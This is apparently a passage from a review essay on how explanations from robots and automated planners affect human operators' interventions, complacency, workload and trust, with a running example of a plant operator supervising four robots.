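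The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6. It made the less sensitive decisions itself and passed the others to the participant, who could always take over a decision or hand it back. In one mission the robot was cautious and passed on every decision above 3.5. In the other it was more independent and passed on only those above 5.0. Participants received about 71% of the decisions from the cautious robot and 19% from the independent one, but only 53% noticed a difference between the two.

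Each participant saw one of three types of explanation. The basic type described the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. The second added a chart of how much each factor, such as the number of victims, contributed to the prediction. The third instead added the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

People who saw the consequences overrode the robot's choice of who should decide more often than people in either of the other groups (p < 0.05 for both comparisons). Most of the difference came from decisions they took over themselves. The chart of factors made no significant difference compared with the basic explanation. None of the explanations significantly affected trust in the robot. The association between the type of explanation and people's interventions was weak, at 0.086 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

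Verhagen used a sensitivity of 4.2 as the threshold for when a person should intervene, because 54 survey respondents on average became uncomfortable at that level with a robot making the decision. By this standard, participants should have taken over the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0 that the independent robot kept, but they did so only 27% of the time. Missed interventions were therefore a bigger problem than unnecessary ones in this range.

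Explaining the consequences probably increased both needed and unnecessary interventions. Among people who saw the consequences, takeovers from the independent robot became more common once sensitivity passed about 4.1, while the rates in the other two groups stayed flat. But people who saw the consequences also took over more often at most lower levels of sensitivity, where takeovers count as inefficient under the standard.

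The threshold rule suggests one reason, which is that a list of consequences can change how much seems to be at stake, even though it may not change the operator's estimate of how likely the robot is to be failing. If B looks larger, the threshold for intervening falls. In interviews, some participants gave a different reason: a person should be responsible for such decisions. One said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions." Someone who thinks this way may take over even if the robot would have made the same choice.

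The standard of 4.2 therefore determines who should decide. Unlike a replay, it doesn't show whether the person's decision was better. Verhagen acknowledges that there is no absolute truth about where to set this standard. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on the share of victims rescued, but most participants rescued everyone, so there was little room for improvement.

### Two student projects

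Two bachelor's theses from Delft tested other styles of explanation on a similar task, each with 40 participants. Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, shortened the explanations as participants gained experience. Participants who got the shortening explanations overrode the robot's allocation of decisions 2.9% of the time, compared with 6% for those whose explanations stayed the same, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly either.

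In *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, Pandeva (2024) told participants general rules about how the robot assigned decisions. For example, if several people were in danger and the temperature was close to the safety limit, the robot would always let the participant decide whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire. These explanations had no significant effect on overrides (p = 0.33), trust or satisfaction. Some of the rules were not very informative. For instance, the reason given for passing one decision to the participant was that sensitivity exceeded the threshold in 30.77% of similar cases.

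These null results are weak evidence against an effect. With 20 people per group and the spread that Ibanez observed, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were roughly 7 percentage points or larger. The override rate was 6%, so it could not fall by that much. The two theses also appear to share a comparison group, so they are not fully independent tests.

The comparison group in the theses also saw an explanation, a detailed chart of the factors behind the robot's prediction, so the results do not show what happens without one. The theses also report overrides as a share of all decisions, without separating necessary overrides from unnecessary ones. Even if the drop in overrides in Ibanez's study was real, people may have understood the robot better, or they may have stopped checking it.

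### Few direct counts

Very few recent studies count interventions directly. Verhagen's firefighting experiment, first published in 2025, seems to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that both counts them and varies the robot's explanations. Jiang and colleagues recorded interventions but gave everyone the same display. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot, but they studied how trust changes during a mission, including when a robot declines to change its priorities immediately.

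Participants in the studies by Verhagen and by Jiang and colleagues supervised one robot at a time. The results therefore cannot show whether people become more selective about intervening when other robots are waiting, or whether an explanation helps them do so.

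## What explanations cost an operator who is already busy

While the operator reads the explanation for Robot 3's plan to use the loading bay, nobody is watching the other three robots or typing the radio log. Yet the robots are meant to free the operator for other work. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that, in most circumstances, automation cannot save people any mental work if they must know everything it is doing and why. A designer therefore needs to know when an explanation is worth the time it takes to read.

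### Eight seconds of reading

Suppose every re-plan prompt includes an explanation that takes 8 seconds to read, and one in ten explanations prevents a needless intervention that would have taken 60 seconds. Over ten prompts, the operator spends 80 seconds reading and saves 60, for a net loss of 20 seconds.

Let t be the reading time, S the length of a needless intervention, and r the share of prompts on which the explanation prevents one. The explanation saves attention if

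- r > t / S

The break-even rate here is 8/60, or about 13% of prompts. At a rate of one in ten, the explanation would save time only if it took less than 6 seconds to read.

A planner that is usually right may never reach that rate, because an explanation cannot prevent more needless interventions than the operator would otherwise make. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, the operator rejected 8 correct plans. Preventing all 8 rejections would save 480 seconds, but reading 100 explanations would take 800 seconds.

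Explanations can still be worthwhile if they improve the plans. Suppose they prevent one extra bad plan in every 100 prompts, and that plan would have wasted an hour of robot time. They then save an average of 36 seconds of robot time per prompt. If three other robots are waiting, 8 seconds of reading uses up 24 seconds of robot time, so reading the explanation still saves time overall. If a bad plan would waste only a few minutes, reading the same explanation takes more time than it saves.

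An explanation can also replace other work. An operator who spends 8 seconds reading an explanation instead of 10 seconds checking the corridor by camera saves 2 seconds, even if the explanation never prevents an intervention. The designer should therefore set t to the reading time minus the checking time it replaces.

### Route changes for a convoy

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied explanations for people doing several jobs at once. Participants supervised a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle as it moved through a simulated city. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as dense fog or a reported threat. Participants could accept the detour or keep to the original route.

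RoboLeader made six suggestions in each half-hour mission, and two of them were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones from their commander's messages, which reported whether a hazard was real or had cleared. It is as if Robot 3 proposed a detour around scaffolding after a radio call had reported that the crew had taken it down.

The commander's messages were mixed with others meant for different units, and a message of some kind arrived about every 30 seconds. Participants also answered 18 questions per mission about the situation and watched camera feeds for hostile people, whom they had to click on. The researchers recruited 76 people, of whom 60 completed the first experiment. (Three of the others fell asleep.) Each of three groups of 20 saw a different amount of RoboLeader's reasoning over three missions:

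- The first group saw only the suggested route change.
- The second group also saw the reason for it.
- The third group saw the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, such as one, four or six hours.

| Average per participant | Suggestion only | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
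| Time to decide | 7.6 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Hostile people found | 44.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 |
| False alarms in that search | 20.8 | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Trust in RoboLeader, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Participants wrongly accepted the agent's suggestions much less often when it gave its reason (p = 0.001). Their correct rejection rate rose from 46% to 81%, while their hit rate stayed above 90%. In the Western Australian experiments, by contrast, only the hit rate improved. As in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the agent was often wrong and participants could check its reasons against the commander's messages, which probably made its mistakes easier to catch.

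Wright and colleagues measure complacency, which is going along with the automation without examining its advice enough, by wrong acceptances. They also looked for unusually quick decisions. People who saw the reason and still accepted a wrong suggestion took 6.1 seconds on average, compared with 8.0 seconds in the group without reasons (p = 0.032), so they may have given it less thought. The evidence is thin because only 11 people in the group with reasons made this mistake.

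Giving participants reasons did not significantly change their overall decision times or their workload, whether they rated the workload themselves or the researchers estimated it from eye movements and pupil size. The groups found about the same number of hostile people, and the group with reasons raised fewer false alarms than the group without them (p = 0.033).

But the experiment limited how much reading could interfere with participants' other tasks. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, and then the simulation paused until they decided. During the pause, the convoy stood still and no hostile people could go by unseen. At the plant, the other robots keep moving while the operator thinks about Robot 3, so the lack of any effect on the search task does not show that reading explanations would leave the operator's other work unaffected.

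### Why the age of a report did not help

Adding the age of the information undid most of the improvement. The third group accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the second (p = 0.016).

Wright and colleagues had predicted a decline at this level because they expected the extra information to overload people. The workload results do not support overload as the cause. The third group rated its overall workload no higher than the second group did, and it reported somewhat less time pressure and frustration. In their conclusions, the researchers instead stress ambiguity. A threat reported six hours ago may have moved on or may still be there, and a participant with no rule for when a report is too old may accept the agent's suggestion.

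Participants also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Of the twelve people in the experiment who answered all 18 suggestions correctly, six were in the third group. That group also included most of the people who saw a reason and still accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. Some participants evidently coped well with the age of a report, while others may have done worse than they would have without it.

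A designer who chose a display by its trust ratings would have chosen the wrong one. The third group trusted RoboLeader significantly more than the second (p = 0.029), although it accepted more of the wrong suggestions. The second group accepted the fewest wrong suggestions and gave the lowest ratings for trust and usability. Its lower trust was reasonable, because it caught more of RoboLeader's mistakes.

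In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also marked possible hazards on the proposed detour. In the first experiment, participants had known only that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. With hazards marked on both routes, access to the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Also showing how old the information was again seemed to encourage complacency, and participants performed worse and decided faster.

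Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm done by ambiguous explanations. At the plant, the map could mark the maintenance crews' jobs. A symbol on the map's loading bay would be quicker to read than a paragraph about the route, and would help the operator judge every robot that passes through. A message such as "scaffolding seen 40 minutes ago" should also include the context needed to interpret it, such as that scaffolding at the plant usually stays up for a day.

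### Less time and other work

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether explanations reduce the harm that time pressure does to decisions. Participants in the Western Australian vehicle task had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. High transparency improved accuracy and raised trust, but it did not reduce the harm done by time pressure.

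As a hypothetical example of such a result, suppose people with 25 seconds choose correctly 82% of the time without an explanation and 87% with one. With 12 seconds, the figures are 76% and 81%. The explanation raises accuracy by 5 points at both time limits, but the shorter limit lowers it by 6 points with or without an explanation. If a designer added explanations so that operators could handle twice as many prompts, accuracy would fall from 82% to 81%.

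The students Gegoff and colleagues tested took longer than 12 seconds on average over a similar task, even with the full calculations on the screen, so people limited to 12 seconds may have had to stop before they had compared the graphs with the map.

Doing a second task also reduces accuracy. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft in which participants judged the advice while doing another task by hand. Transparency did not remove the loss of accuracy there either.

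Busy people also check an AI system's alerts less. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025), 30 people did several drone-control tasks at once, with an AI system that helped with one of them and offered basic explanations. As workload rose, participants performed worse on the assisted task and relied more on the system, especially when the task had low priority. They also verified fewer of its alerts, although many were false.

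Task priority significantly affected how much participants used the explanations, but workload did not. Whether the operator reads about Robot 3 may therefore depend on how important the robot seems compared with the radio log. If the plant's managers judge operators mainly by the log, operators will probably pay less attention to the planner's reasons, however well the designers present them.

Lehman's (2019) master's thesis, *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, found no benefit from extra information in a demanding task. Participants in a simulated surveillance mission could hand work over to an automated aid. The aid's reliability varied, and each participant saw three amounts of information about its reasoning. Greater reliability increased trust, but the amount of information affected neither trust nor how often or how quickly participants handed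 over work.

Lehman suggests that the main task may have left participants no time to look at anything beyond the recommendation. Participants were also reluctant to give up control, even when the aid was highly reliable and doing the work themselves made them run out of time. An explanation meant to reduce needless interventions may have little effect on an operator who prefers to stay in control.

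### A display for army aviators

Transparency made matters worse in a US Army test with 24 qualified aviators. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had them work on four subtasks at once in a standard laboratory simulation (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, technical report, 2026). Software estimated each aviator's workload and could automate part of the work when needed.

The researchers varied two features, and every aviator tried all four combinations. A transparent display showed the state of the automation and its reasons, while an opaque one did not. Under voluntary handover, the aviator chose whether to activate the automation, and under forced handover, the software activated it.

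The transparent display increased workload (p = 0.002), contrary to the researchers' expectations. It also made the aviators less efficient at multitasking and worse at monitoring the system. Their understanding of the situation and their predictions of what would come next were better with the opaque display (p = 0.005). The transparent display had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.098).

Voluntary handover had clearer benefits. Aviators kept a better understanding of the situation during handovers (p < 0.001), and their reliance on the automation was better calibrated. The opaque display with voluntary handover gave the best results overall, and the transparent display with forced handover gave the worst. Vogl and colleagues recommend the first combination as the default, with transparency available on demand or in selected phases of a flight.

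These results seem to contradict the combined Western Australian experiments, in which high transparency lowered workload and sped up correct decisions. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the benefits in their own 2023 experiment to icons and graphs, and suspect that the text in other studies gave operators more to take in. The display's purpose probably matters too. The Western Australian graphs showed sums that participants would otherwise have had to do in their heads, so reading them replaced some of the work. The aviators' display described the automation, which gave them more to watch during their four subtasks.

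Faster decisions can also come from less checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), transparency reduced both decision time and how much participants checked. The paper counts both as benefits. But on higher-risk missions, participants checked more, reported a higher workload and rejected more of the wrong advice. Checking less helps only if the explanation has already given the operator the information the check would have provided.

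The aviators were sharing tasks with automation, not judging a proposed route, so the test cannot show whether a transparent display would help someone catch a bad plan. It does give a reason to measure workload separately for each new display, since a display that follows the principles of transparency can still take more attention than it saves.

### Letting the operator choose how much to see

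Showing reasons only on request should reduce the time operators spend reading. People also pay more attention to information they expect to be valuable, so an operator who has asked for an explanation may study it more closely than an operator who gets one every time.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two 2025 experiments, with 73 and 88 participants. Each person completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency and 50 in which they chose the level. In the first experiment, they made that choice before they saw the advice. In the second, they started with the simple display and could click for more information at any time.

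| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose high transparency | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Participants who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

The additional information appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen, yet people left it closed on most missions. In the first experiment, they chose high transparency for missions they had rated as harder, at 5.5 out of 10 on average compared with 3.9 for the others (p < 0.001). They did not choose it significantly more often on high-risk missions (40%) than on low-risk ones (37%, p = 0.10), although a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus.

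People were no more accurate when they could choose the display than with either fixed one. They accepted more right plans than with fixed low transparency, but were not significantly better at telling right plans from wrong ones. In the first experiment, they rated their workload higher after the missions with a choice (p = 0.02), perhaps because choosing takes effort. In the second experiment, where people rated their workload after every mission, there was no significant difference.

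It is hard to tell whether participants opened the explanation often enough, because they mostly opened it on difficult missions, where mistakes are more likely anyway. The researchers therefore could not fairly compare accuracy with and without it. People also may not know when they need help, so Tatasciore and colleagues propose showing an estimate of each mission's difficulty, perhaps based on how well the person has done on similar missions.

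An earlier experiment by Vered and colleagues (2020), which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, gave a more favourable result. Participants who could request information did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster and trusted the system more than participants who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and their accuracy was similar. But stepping through every screen is slow, so almost any way of skipping some should save time. Tatasciore and colleagues compared choice with displays that people could take in at a glance or ignore, which left less time to save. Neither team found that choice made decisions more accurate.

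Letting operators choose which explanations to open saves time only if they pick the useful ones often enough. Suppose the operator at the plant opens four explanations in every ten, which takes 32 seconds. If the operator chooses at random, there is a 40% chance of opening the one that would prevent a 60-second intervention. This saves 24 seconds on average, leaving a net loss of 8 seconds. To break even, the operator must pick the useful explanation at least 53% of the time. If deciding whether to open each explanation takes another second, the figure rises to 70%.

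Operators may improve those odds by choosing which explanations to open based on how difficult a plan looks, but this fails when a bad plan looks simple, as the route through the loading bay does. The prompt should therefore show the facts that could change the decision, whatever else the operator chooses to open.

### Explaining before and after the mission

Another way to save attention is to give part of the explanation when the operator is less busy. Before the shift, the operator could learn what the planner's map includes, how the planner ranks routes and what it will do in common situations. After the shift, they could review the day's prompts and their outcomes. During the shift, the screen would show only what these sessions had not covered.

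Miller's idea of delegation is one way to decide what to leave out. Operators who have told a robot what to do, and within what limits, already know much of what to expect from it. Suppose the operator and the planner have agreed that Robot 3 may use the loading bay if the east corridor is blocked, unless a crew is working there. The prompt can then be as short as "Corridor blocked. Bay clear of crews?" The operator knows why the question matters and can answer it from the radio log.

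Such a prompt might take 2 seconds to read instead of 8. It would then take 200 prompts to recover the time spent on a 20-minute briefing, since 1,200 seconds divided by 6 seconds is 200. With four robots that each need help every four minutes, the operator would reach that number in three hours and 20 minutes, if every request concerned a situation from the briefing. Fewer prompts would be enough to justify the briefing if it took place before the robots set out, when the operator's time is less valuable.

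*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) offers some support for explaining in advance. Participants had to avoid collisions in a simplified ship simulation with help from an imperfect decision aid. In the first experiment, they followed the aid's advice more often and performed better when the instructions explained which features of the situation it used. In the second, showing the aid's estimated confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit.

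The explanations in the two experiments differed in content as well as timing, so timing may not account for the difference in results. Greater compliance also does not mean that people became better at spotting wrong advice. Still, the instructions took up none of the participants' attention during the task, which is the main appeal of explaining early.

This approach takes more training than a label on a screen does. Wright and colleagues' participants trained for about an hour and a half, and had to recall every map symbol and its meaning before they could start. The last-block results in Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment suggest that practice matters too. Operators who have learned how the planner behaves must also be told whenever that behavior changes. If a software update lets Robot 3 use the loading bay without asking, an operator who relies on last month's briefing will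 wait for a prompt that the robot no longer sends.

The operator and the robot also need to use words in the same way. "Clear of crews" might mean that nobody is in the loading bay now, or that nobody will be there before the robot leaves. The crew with the hoses starts at 10:05, so whether the bay is clear at 10:00 depends on which meaning the operator intends. A review at the end of the shift could reveal the misunderstanding and show whether the routes the operator rejected would have worked, but it would come too late to keep the robot out of the water.

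Explanations given in advance work least well for unforeseen events. If a pipe bursts in the north passage and the briefing didn't cover leaks, a two-word prompt will mean little to the operator, who then needs the full reason at what is probably the busiest moment of the shift. The planner can switch to a longer explanation, but only if it can detect that the briefing didn't cover the situation. Robot 3's planner could not have detected this with the hosing.
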